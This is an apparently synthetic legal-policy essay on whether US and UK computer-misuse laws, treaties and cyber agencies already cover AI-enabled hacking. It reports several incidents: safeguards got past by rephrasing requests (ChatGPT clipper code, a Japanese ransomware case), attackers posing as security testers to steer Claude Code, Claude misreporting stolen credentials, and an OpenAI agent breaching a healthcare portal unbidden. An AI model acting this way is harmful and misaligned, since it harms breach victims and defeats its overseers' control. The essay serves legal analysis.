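# Whether existing cybercrime law and cyber-defence agencies already cover AI-enabled attacks

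## The laws and agencies that deal with computer attacks

A computer-misuse statute is a criminal law against entering, damaging or interfering with computers without permission. The main federal one in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), and the United Kingdom has the Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Both countries also have a cyber-defence agency, a national body that warns of attacks, advises on protection and helps victims respond. Legislators designed most of these laws and agencies with human hackers in mind. AI systems can now help a person break into a computer, and an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) may break into one without being told to. Some lawmakers, trade groups and scholars hold that existing laws and agencies already deal with such attacks, so no AI-specific rules are needed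 for them.

Special laws on hacking exist because theft and trespass statutes were a poor match for crimes that leave owners in possession of their property, as Justice Barrett (2021) recalled in *Van Buren v. United States*. A hacker who copies a file, for example, doesn't take it away from its owner. Congress passed the first federal computer-crime law in 1984. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress, repeats the story that President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war through a military computer, and asked his advisers whether it could happen. The 1984 law covered only national-security information, financial information and government computers. Congress rewrote it in 1986 and has widened it several times since. All fifty states also have computer-misuse statutes.

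### How a hacking offence is built

The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, includes the case of Glen Mangham, who got into Facebook's computers and changed how various programs there worked. Facebook spent $200,000 responding. The case did not involve AI. Mangham pleaded guilty to three offences, so prosecutors did not have to prove them.

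The offence in section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* requires a person to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The computer can be the hacker's own, so the offence is complete once he sends the command, whether or not he gets in. Reading a colleague's screen over her shoulder is not an offence under this section, because the reader does not make a computer do anything.

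The access must also be unauthorised, meaning that the person lacks permission to use the computer or that part of it. Under section 17 of the Act, access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control that kind of access and no consent from anyone who has that right.

The prosecutor must also prove a mental element (*mens rea*), which may be intent, knowledge or recklessness. For section 1, the hacker must intend to secure access and know that he has no permission. Recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of causing a harm, is not enough. The intent can be quite vague, so someone who goes in with no clear idea of what he will find is still guilty.

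Section 3 deals with damage, and it applied to Mangham because he changed Facebook's programs. It covers anyone who knows that their act is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer, program or data or is reckless about doing so, even if no damage results.

An American prosecutor with the same facts would have to show actual damage for the completed offence, but could do so easily. Damage under the CFAA includes corrupting data or software and making a system unavailable, and Mangham had altered Facebook's programs. The $200,000 would also matter, because a loss of $5,000 or more can turn a misdemeanour into a felony.

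### The American and British offences

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has seven categories of offence, five of which are relevant to AI. The text of the Act is in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

Prosecutors charge § 1030(a)(2) most often. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information from certain financial records, a federal agency or any "protected computer". Courts read "protected computer" as covering any computer connected to the internet, and a computer abroad counts if its use affects American commerce. Looking at data is enough to "obtain" it. Berris explains that the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to get in without permission, but not that the defendant wanted the information for any purpose.

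The fraud offence, § 1030(a)(4), is narrower. The access must further a fraud and yield something of value. If the only thing obtained is use of the computer, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. Looking at records out of curiosity does not qualify. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had browsed confidential records, because the government had no evidence that he meant to do anything with them.

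Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences for causing damage. Paragraph (A) covers people who send a program, code or command in order to cause damage. It doesn't require a break-in, so flooding a server with traffic until it fails is enough. Paragraphs (B) and (C) both require intentional access without authorisation. Paragraph (B) applies if the intruder recklessly causes damage, and (C) applies if the intruder causes both damage and loss, with no need to prove a mental state about either. Copying a file without altering anything fits (a)(2) much better than any of these offences.

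Section 1030(a)(6) covers trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud. It is rarely used, and Berris found only 33 reported federal cases mentioning it by December 2022. Section 1030(a)(7) covers extortion, including ransomware attacks. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. Prosecutors can add charges from outside the CFAA, such as wire fraud or theft of trade secrets.

The table sets these offences beside the nearest British ones. The sentences are maximum prison terms, for a first offence in the American column.

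| Conduct | CFAA: mental element and sentence | Computer Misuse Act: mental element and sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting in, or getting at data | (a)(2): intent to access without or beyond authorisation. 1 year, or 5 if done for gain, to further another crime or civil wrong, or for information worth over $5,000 | Section 1: intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised. 2 years |
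| Getting in to commit another crime | (a)(4): knowledge, and intent to defraud. 5 years | Section 2: as section 1, plus intent to commit or facilitate a serious further offence. 5 years |
| Deliberate damage | (a)(5)(A): knowing transmission, and intent to cause damage. 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm such as $5,000 of loss | Section 3: knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent to impair. 10 years |
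| Reckless damage | (a)(5)(B): intent to access, and recklessness about damage. 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm | Section 3: knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and recklessness about impairment. 10 years |
| Damage the intruder neither intended nor foresaw | (a)(5)(C): intent to access only. 1 year | No counterpart |
| Death, injury or damage on a national scale | (a)(5)(A), where the offender also attempts, knows of or is reckless about serious injury or death. 20 years for injury, life for death | Section 3ZA: knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about serious damage to welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. 14 years, or life in the worst cases |
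| Supplying the means | (a)(6), passwords and similar information: knowledge, and intent to defraud. 1 year | Section 3A, any article including a program: intent that someone use it for an offence, or belief that someone is likely to. 2 years |
| Extortion | (a)(7): intent to extort. 5 years | None in this Act; prosecutors use the law of blackmail |

Carelessness alone is not enough for any of these offences. Even (a)(5)(C), the least demanding on damage, requires that the person meant to gain access. The British supply offence is much broader than the American one, but it requires "belief", and suspicion about a buyer is not enough. Sections 3 and 3ZA treat causing an act as doing it, so using something else to carry out the act does not by itself avoid liability. Parliament has amended the Act several times, but the official edition of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, current to 10 September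 2026, contains no offence specific to AI.

In the United States, § 1030(g) also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or an injunction within two years. The case must involve one of five factors. For a business, the easiest to show is probably loss of at least $5,000 within a year; the others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain federal computers. (Berris also lists damage to ten or more computers, but under the statute that factor increases criminal penalties and does not support a civil claim.) "Loss" includes the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Some courts accept these costs alone, while others require proof that service was interrupted.

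### What counts as authorisation

Most of these American offences depend on authorisation, a word Congress never defined. The Supreme Court addressed part of this problem in *Van Buren*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database for an acquaintance who was to pay him around $5,000 and was secretly working with the FBI. Van Buren had a valid login but knew that his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access under (a)(2), and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

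The Court reversed. Congress had defined exceeding authorised access as using one's access to obtain information that one "is not entitled so to obtain", and much of the case depended on the word "so". The government read it as bringing in any limit on the circumstances of a search, including its purpose. Barrett read it as referring back to the method just mentioned in the definition, using a computer one has permission to access. On her reading, an employee commits an offence by getting into a folder that is off limits, but not by opening a permitted folder for a bad reason. She called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". She wrote that the government's reading would make criminals of people who send personal email from a work computer or break a website's terms of service. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that whether someone is "entitled" to information depends on the circumstances, and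 that in ordinary English Van Buren had plainly exceeded his access.

Courts have not settled what counts as a gate. A password requirement does, but the Supreme Court declined in a footnote to decide whether a contract or a policy can, and lower courts have since disagreed. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a company collecting data from public web pages was not acting "without authorization", even after LinkedIn had sent it a cease-and-desist letter, because a public page has no gate. A federal court in Utah thought a jury could reasonably find that someone did act without authorization by guessing the addresses of pages that had no password but were obviously sensitive. The digital-rights group EFF argues in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that the law is still vague enough to frighten off honest security researchers. Since 2022 the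 Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting people "solely" for good-faith research, but EFF points out that this is only a promise of restraint.

British courts have decided cases with very similar facts. In *Bignell*, two police officers had an operator pull records from the police national computer for their private use, and the court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence. In the later *Allison* case, the House of Lords found that an employee did commit the offence when she opened customer accounts she knew she had no authority to view. But an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore tells prosecutors to look at the employment contract, and even at oral advice and office practice. It is uncertain how far American courts can use such material after *Van Buren*.

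### Treaties

Attackers are often in another country, and three international instruments try to make national laws similar enough for police to cooperate.

Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, agree to criminalise illegal access, interference with data and systems, and the misuse of hacking tools, and to help one another collect evidence. The convention opened for signature in 2001 and took effect in 2004. According to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, it now has 82 parties, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026) estimates that 85% of states have used it as a guide or at least an inspiration for their own laws. A newer protocol on sharing electronic evidence had only four ratifications by April 2026.

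EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise much the same conduct and sets a minimum length for their maximum sentences. Britain, then a member, amended its own Act in 2015 to comply.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to be global. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states can sign until 31 December 2026. It needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. That looks some way off, since Vietnam was only the third state to ratify, in April 2026 (Việt Nam News, *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, and the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. Member states failed to agree on rules of procedure in January 2026, and in November Anjum and Abdalla (2026),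 in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, still described the convention as untested. Governments are still due to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, worries that this gives Russia an opening to press for more state control of information.

### Agencies, police and prosecutors

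Cyber-defence agencies help prevent and respond to attacks rather than catch criminals. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes warnings about software flaws that attackers are exploiting, helps organisations that ask, and can direct civilian federal agencies to fix their systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government, companies and the public, and helps manage the response to serious incidents. The EU's agency, ENISA, analyses threats, prepares certification schemes for products and supports cooperation among national response teams, which handle the incidents.

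The police investigate computer attacks. In the US, the CFAA authorises the Secret Service, alongside other agencies, to investigate offences under the act, and gives the FBI the lead in cases involving espionage or national-security information. The Justice Department prosecutes. In Britain, the National Crime Agency investigates the most serious cases, and regional and local forces investigate others. The Crown Prosecution Service prosecutes in England and Wales. Europol supports the national police forces of the EU but has no power of arrest.

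After an attack on a hospital, a cyber-defence agency would help get the wards working again and warn other hospitals about the flaw the attackers used, while detectives tried to find out who did it. These two jobs can conflict, because wiping and rebuilding a machine is often the quickest way to restore a service but can destroy the evidence.

### Punishing attackers and preventing attacks

The offences above apply to attackers, and courts enforce them after someone has broken the law. Preventive duties apply before any attack, usually to the operator or manufacturer that could stop it. For example, the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires many operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their security risks and to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These duties apply whether or not anyone identifies the attacker.

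The CFAA places no such duty on the owner of a computer or the maker of its software. Victims also cannot use the Act's civil claim, § 1030(g), to sue over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware, so they would have to sue the manufacturer under some other law.

Criminal law is partly preventive. The threat of prison presumably deters some people, and the offences of attempt, conspiracy and supplying tools let police step in before any damage occurs. But prosecuting these offences requires a suspect within reach and proof of what that person intended, knew or believed. A regulator can often enforce a preventive duty without either. An AI-specific rule, meaning a legal duty that falls on a party because it develops or deploys AI, would often be preventive. For example, a duty to test a model's hacking abilities before release would bind the developer even if nobody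 ever used the model to attack anything.

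## The argument that existing law is enough, and how to test it

Few opponents of AI-specific rules think that AI-enabled attacks are harmless. They doubt that governments need new law to deal with them. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Hacking is a crime whatever tool the hacker uses.
2. Laws that name no particular technology stay useful for longer than laws that do.
3. Agencies, police forces and courts that deal with computer attacks already exist.
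4. Rules on how companies develop AI burden startups, defenders and open research, and do little to stop criminals.

If all four are true, a government worried about AI-enabled attacks should enforce the laws it has, perhaps with more money and better training, and leave AI developers alone. Most people who make this argument are writing about AI in general, and some never mention hacking.

### Who holds each premise

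Hasala Ariyaratne, then a law student at Georgetown, applied the argument to hacking in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Cybercrime* (2023). The CFAA punishes people for getting into a computer without authorisation, so it makes no difference whether the intruder wrote the code or had ChatGPT write it. Ariyaratne had three replies to the objection that chatbots let many more people produce malicious code: OpenAI had built restrictions into ChatGPT, prosecutors could meet more hacking with more prosecutions, and new criminal laws might discourage companies from experimenting.

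These replies are weaker than the main point. The same essay describes how researchers at Recorded Future, a security company, got round ChatGPT's restrictions. ChatGPT would have refused to write a "clipper", a program that steals cryptocurrency, so they asked for a program that swaps the contents of the clipboard whenever someone copies a cryptocurrency address. More prosecution works only if the police can find more suspects. Ariyaratne opposed only new criminal laws, and the essay recommends civil regulation of AI, though to address biased algorithms rather than break-ins.

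Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the DiploFoundation, gives a more general reason in CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation*: law governs people and the organisations they create, and AI is only a tool. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* makes much the same argument: courts should look at what a criminal did and the harm it caused. But Kurbalija thinks existing law is enough only if governments enforce it and cut back immunities such as Section 230, an American law that he believes now shields companies from liability for harm done with AI. He wants the companies that develop AI or profit from it to be held responsible for that harm, so his version of the argument is compatible with making developers pay for a break-in.

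The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, makes the most careful case for technology-neutral law in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It argues that a law that covers only harm done with AI leaves a loophole for anyone who does the same harm by other means, and discourages firms from using AI even where the older method is just as dangerous. Stephen King, one of the commissioners, had already predicted in *The best way to regulate AI* (2024) that rules written for one technology would soon be obsolete.

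The history of hacking law only partly fits this premise. Forty years on, prosecutors can still use the CFAA against someone who hacks with AI. But the CFAA is a technology-specific law, which Congress needed because the older, neutral laws on theft and trespass fitted hacking badly. The Productivity Commission accepts that neutral laws can fall short. It calls AI-specific regulation a "last resort" for cases where governments can't adapt existing law and technology-neutral rules are impractical or inadequate. It gives cars as an example of a justified exception, since Australia requires vehicle models to meet design rules before anyone can import them.

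Advocates usually support the claim that existing agencies can handle AI harms by listing those agencies. In 2023 the trade association NetChoice published a one-page table matching harms from AI with the American bodies that already handle them, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for biased hiring. King names five Australian regulators and thinks they should run test cases to show how existing rules apply to AI. The International Center for Law & Economics says agencies have "enormous authority and power to find and punish" people who misuse AI. That seems optimistic about hackers, who are often abroad and hard to identify. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, concedes that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need help to share information.

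Perault was writing for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and his main concern was the burden on developers. He argues that if someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers don't write separate rules for making hammers. Large companies can put dozens of lawyers to work on rules about model development, but startups can't. The firm invests in startups, so it has a stake in this. He adds that such rules "will not change whether a criminal is held liable". That is true, but requiring developers to watch for customers using their models to hack might still stop some break-ins.

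The International Center for Law & Economics also thinks it would be fruitless to look for rules that make misuse impossible, and that heavy rules would hold back the AI tools that could combat it. A rule can be worth having even if it only makes misuse rarer. The concern about heavy rules is serious, though, because attackers and the people trying to fix software use the same skill to find flaws. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes further, concluding that AI adds no new risk on balance because it helps attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, because both sides can improve while a small hospital with old software ends up worse off. The same document also predicts that AI will let people with minimal skills attack critical infrastructure.

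Most of the evidence on cost comes from other fields. The Productivity Commission cites research on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, including a study that found it halved the number of new apps entering the market. I would be cautious about applying that figure to AI rules, because the GDPR covers businesses of every size, while many recent proposals for AI rules cover only the largest developers.

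A better reason to doubt that such rules would stop criminals is that many models come from other countries. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, one presidential adviser argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should harden American systems rather than constrain American companies. A duty on American developers would do little to stop an attacker who downloads a foreign model.

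### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump turned much of this argument into policy in an order the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In section 4 he told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, and he named the CFAA, the wire-fraud statute and the statute on fraud with identity documents. The section expressly includes people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

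The order provides no new money for prosecutors and creates no new offence, which only Congress could do. Section 4 is written for cases where somebody uses AI to commit a crime, so it offers little guidance on an agent that breaks into a system without being told to.

Section 3 rules out reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence or approval before a company releases a model. It asks agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Much of the rest of the order is about defence. For example, CISA must issue directives to protect civilian federal systems and help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

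Even the voluntary part of the order nearly prevented it from being signed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that Trump had planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after a call that morning from David Sacks, previously the White House's lead on AI. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary reviews would become licensing in all but name and let China catch up. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that early access would delay some releases and let officials favour certain companies, but they think the cyber threat justifies these drawbacks. They also warn that a government with no settled process would probably overreact to the first serious attack. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, reports that the text Trump eventually signed was nearly identical to a leaked draft.

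Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, then lifted the controls on 30 June. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime".

One part of the order goes beyond the claim that existing law is enough. It requires agencies to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". That information is useful mainly for preventing attacks, since prosecutors hardly need it to convict someone under the CFAA.

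### Who has changed position

Many people still make the original argument. In July 2026, *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discussed whether existing laws already deal with many of the risks attributed to AI. In it, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued that governments were regulating the technology before they understood it. Sacks has not changed his position. In August he accused Anthropic's chief executive of wanting a "DMV for AI", according to the headline of *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026). The DMV is the American office that registers cars and licenses drivers, so his jibe refers to the same industry that the Productivity Commission used as its exception.

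a16z has moved a little. Its roadmap still starts from existing criminal law, and asks the Justice Department to look for gaps and recommend targeted fixes. But it also suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, and that Congress could require developers to publish some basic facts about their models. The facts it lists include the languages a model supports and the terms of its licence. None of them would tell anyone how well it can hack.

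NetChoice has changed its emphasis. In March 2026 it opposed a Connecticut bill, arguing in part that the state's consumer and privacy laws already addressed AI-related risks (NetChoice, 2026). By May it was opposing an Illinois bill, since enacted, on the grounds that no recognised standards or certified auditors existed for the safety audits the bill required, and that terms such as "meaningful human oversight" were too vague (NetChoice, 2026). The bill uses that phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes criminal conduct by an AI system that no human is meaningfully overseeing. NetChoice did not argue that hacking law already covered such conduct.

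Australia has most clearly reversed its reliance on existing law. In December 2025 its government published a plan that relied on existing, largely technology-neutral law, and the Productivity Commission welcomed it. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister announced mandatory national standards in *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese Government, 2026). In *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects supporting legislation in early 2027. The standards mostly cover data centres, creators' rights and responsible use, so they don't show that ministers had lost confidence in hacking law.

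Parliament then set up a committee to review whether existing laws were adequate, including on cyber security. In September, news emerged that an OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to the healthcare system in June. The committee cited the breach in October when it urged the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report, in November, made more than 40 recommendations. One was for a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

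Some large developers are now asking for rules themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on the day Trump signed his order, while two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, were circulating a bipartisan draft. Anthropic had supported state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* concludes that transparency is no longer sufficient and asks for government power to block dangerous deployments. The International Center for Law & Economics would be suspicious of this, because established firms can profit from rules that raise their rivals' costs. That concern is fair, but Anthropic's proposal would spare most startups because it would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

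### Four questions to put to the argument

The Productivity Commission recommends checking existing law for gaps before writing new law. It wants reviewers to ask, for example, how AI might prevent effective enforcement and how automation might undercut laws that focus on workers or operators. The question about automation matters for hacking because the offences depend on what a person intended or knew. But the completed reviews the Commission lists came from Australia's health department, its medicines regulator and its Treasury, none of which is responsible for computer crime.

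Such a review should test each premise against AI-enabled attacks. If hacking is a crime whatever the tool, each kind of attack should satisfy every element of some offence. If law governs people and not tools, some person or company should be legally responsible for the attack. Agencies matter only if they can find that person or company and take action. Anyone who opposes new duties on developers needs to know whether someone else already has a duty to prevent the attack.

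| Question | What a "yes" requires |
| --- | --- |
| Is the act an offence? | Conduct that fits the statute, no authorisation, and a person with the required mental element |
| Can a person or company be held liable? | A user, supplier or developer whom a court could convict or order to pay |
| Can authorities detect and reach them? | Someone who notices the attack, evidence of who was behind it, and a court with power over them |
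| Must anyone prevent it? | A legal duty on some party that applies before the attack |

The table omits the premise about technology-neutral law because that premise is about remedies. It becomes relevant once one of the answers is "no" and a legislature has to decide how to respond.

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to copy the patient records of a small clinic in Leeds, knowing he has no permission. He is plainly liable for an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act. But the law can't in practice be enforced against him, because the clinic notices nothing for four months, by which time it has deleted its logs, and he lives in a country that won't extradite him. The Act doesn't require the clinic, its software supplier or the agent's developer to do anything to stop him. Whether they had to depends on other law, such as any duty on the clinic to secure its records.

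This is an AI-assisted intrusion, in which a person orders the break-in and an AI system helps carry it out. The Australian breach looks more like an undirected intrusion, in which an AI agent breaks in without anyone telling it to. OpenAI has apologised and, according to Xinhua, has added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model misuses the internet. That suggests nobody ordered the breach and, if so, even the first answer is in doubt.

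Answering "no" to the first question does not settle the second, because a company might have to pay compensation for carelessness even if nobody has committed a crime.

### Common errors in judging coverage

A law can prohibit an attack without preventing it, and it is easy to confuse the two. The man in the example broke the law as soon as he instructed the agent, but the clinic still lost its records. The threat of prison does little to deter people who don't expect to be caught.

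People who favour new rules can wrongly treat a gap in existing law as proof that an AI-specific rule would fill it. If hacking statutes don't cover intrusions that an AI carries out without a person directing it, a legislature could instead amend the mental element of the offence. If the problem is that police can't trace attackers, they may need more investigators. An AI-specific rule might also miss the attack. Anthropic's proposal, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies above its financial thresholds, so it would not reach someone who hacks with a smaller model.

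Conclusions about AI law in general also may not hold for hacking. The NetChoice table covers discrimination, deceptive marketing, copyright and defamation, but not computer break-ins. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about Britain, calling the law on AI "patchy and confused" and finding that no single body coordinates the regulators. But the committee was concerned with equality, privacy and redress, so its conclusion has little bearing on the Computer Misuse Act.

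Voluntary measures can be mistaken for legal duties. OpenAI's new monitoring may well prevent another breach, but a company can usually drop a measure it chose to adopt. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua.

Judgements about coverage also go out of date. In 2023 Ariyaratne could reasonably doubt that ChatGPT would speed up phishing, because a person would probably have to check what it wrote. Three years later Anthropic reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The CFAA may cover an attack as well as it did in 2023, even as attacks become too numerous for the police to investigate.

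## When a person uses AI to break in: offences and prosecutions

Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. That assumption holds when a person uses AI to break in, so the argument that existing law is enough should be strongest in these cases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on two such cases in 2025. In both, the attackers used Claude Code, an AI agent meant for programmers.

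### Two operations and the offences they fit

In the first operation, a single criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The attacker copied data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude Code helped choose what to steal and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic gave no figure for the AI's share of the work.

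The second operation was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) puts the AI's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90%. The campaign had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

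That percentage measures labour rather than control. People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. A jury deciding who intended the break-in would give much more weight to what the operator did in those minutes.

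The table matches what the attackers did in the two operations to American and English offences.

| Act | United States | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to get in | Attempt under the CFAA, if the attacker went far enough | Computer Misuse Act, section 1, even if the attacker never got in |
| Getting in and copying data | CFAA (a)(2) | Section 1 |
| Getting in to prepare for extortion | CFAA (a)(2), with the higher maximum for acting for gain | Section 2, with blackmail as the further offence |
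| Writing malicious programs | No CFAA offence until someone uses or tries to use them | Section 3A, if the writer intends them for an offence |
| Altering victims' systems, for example to display a ransom note | CFAA (a)(5)(A), if the attacker meant to cause damage | Section 3 |
| Threatening to publish stolen data | CFAA (a)(7) | Blackmail, under the Theft Act 1968 |
| Stealing secrets for a foreign state | CFAA (a)(1) for national-security information; economic espionage for trade secrets | National Security Act 2023, as well as section 1 |

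Every act matches an offence in at least one column, and nearly all match one in both. The main difference concerns malicious programs that nobody has used yet. The laws also differ in ways that can matter when the AI makes mistakes. Claude sometimes told the spies that it had obtained passwords that did not work. Trying such a password would be at most an attempt in America, but in Britain it could be the full section 1 offence.

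Working for a foreign government wouldn't excuse the spies, because the CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigations and intelligence work by American agencies but not by foreign ones. The British Act also applies to attackers abroad if the target computer is in the UK.

### Why the AI counts as a tool

The phrase "causes a computer to perform any function" in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act describes fairly exactly what a person does when giving orders to an AI agent. American law reaches a similar result through 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which makes a person who wilfully causes an act to be done as guilty as if he had done it himself, if doing it himself would have been a crime.

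In its advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the American law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to hold users criminally liable if they deliberately tell an AI agent to hack. It reasons that the mental element belongs to the user, that the break-in is the foreseeable result of the instructions, and that the agent is not an independent actor whose choices break the link between the user's intent and the crime. The firm notes that no court had yet considered criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents, but its prediction is a safe one where the user ordered the break-in.

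The agent's independence creates a smaller problem about intent. In the extortion case, Claude Code made some decisions about how to get into networks and what to take, so the criminal may not have known every detail in advance. The British Act doesn't require that knowledge, because the intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data. An American prosecutor would argue that someone who orders an agent to find and rob vulnerable companies intends to enter whichever ones it finds.

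If the agent also crashes a hospital server, which the criminal never wanted, CFAA (a)(5)(C) requires only that he intended the access and that it caused damage and loss. Section 3 of the British Act requires at least recklessness about the impairment, but someone who sends an agent into hospital networks will find it hard to deny that he saw the risk.

In both operations the attackers told Claude that they were security testers, and in the extortion case the criminal claimed to have official contracts. Lying to a model doesn't create authorisation, which has to come from someone with rights over the target computer. The lie would probably help the prosecution, because it suggests that the attackers knew they didn't have permission.

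### Whether AI changes the charge or the sentence

Using AI is not an element of any of these offences, and neither Act sets a higher maximum sentence for it. It can still lengthen a sentence indirectly. An attack on seventeen victims can lead to seventeen counts, and the federal sentencing guidelines recommend more prison time for larger losses, more victims and "sophisticated means". That last factor is awkward to apply to a novice with a capable agent, because the means may be sophisticated even though the novice is unskilled. In 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous.

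Ramaswamy, who has experience as a federal prosecutor but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Critical Update Needed* that maximum sentences under the CFAA were already too low. Wire fraud carries up to twenty years, at least twice the maximum for most CFAA offences, so prosecutors routinely charge members of hacking gangs with wire fraud and other non-CFAA crimes.

Two extortion cases that prosecutors did not present as AI cases give an idea of actual sentences. A judge gave Matthew Lane, a student who hacked two American companies, four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice. Cameron Wagenius, a former soldier who conspired to hack and extort telecommunications companies, got 70 months (US Department of Justice, *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme*, 2026). Both sentences are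 well below twenty years, so raising the maximum for hacking with AI might make little difference to offenders like these.

Ramaswamy also objects to how the law treats gangs. Congress put conspiracy back into the CFAA in 2008 without clearly setting a penalty, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section warns prosecutors not to rely on it. The general conspiracy statute has a maximum sentence of only five years. Ramaswamy wants a new offence, modelled on the laws against organised crime, for taking part in a ransomware "enterprise".

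AI might make that reform less useful than it looks. A conspiracy needs at least two people, and an AI agent is not a person. South Korean police said in October 2026 that one hacker using AI had carried out an attack on a scale that used to take a whole organisation (何, 2026, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*). Someone who replaces his accomplices with software commits the same hacking offences, but may escape the heavier penalties that legislators designed for groups.

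### Prosecutions so far

Police and prosecutors already apply existing laws to AI-enabled crime. In 2024 a Japanese court sentenced Ryuki Hayashi, 25, to three years for making ransomware with generative AI. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he got past the safeguards by rephrasing his requests, and that he said he had finished the code in under six hours. Creating the program was itself the crime in Japan, and an English prosecutor could probably use section 3A on the same facts, but an American one would need evidence that he had used the program or tried to.

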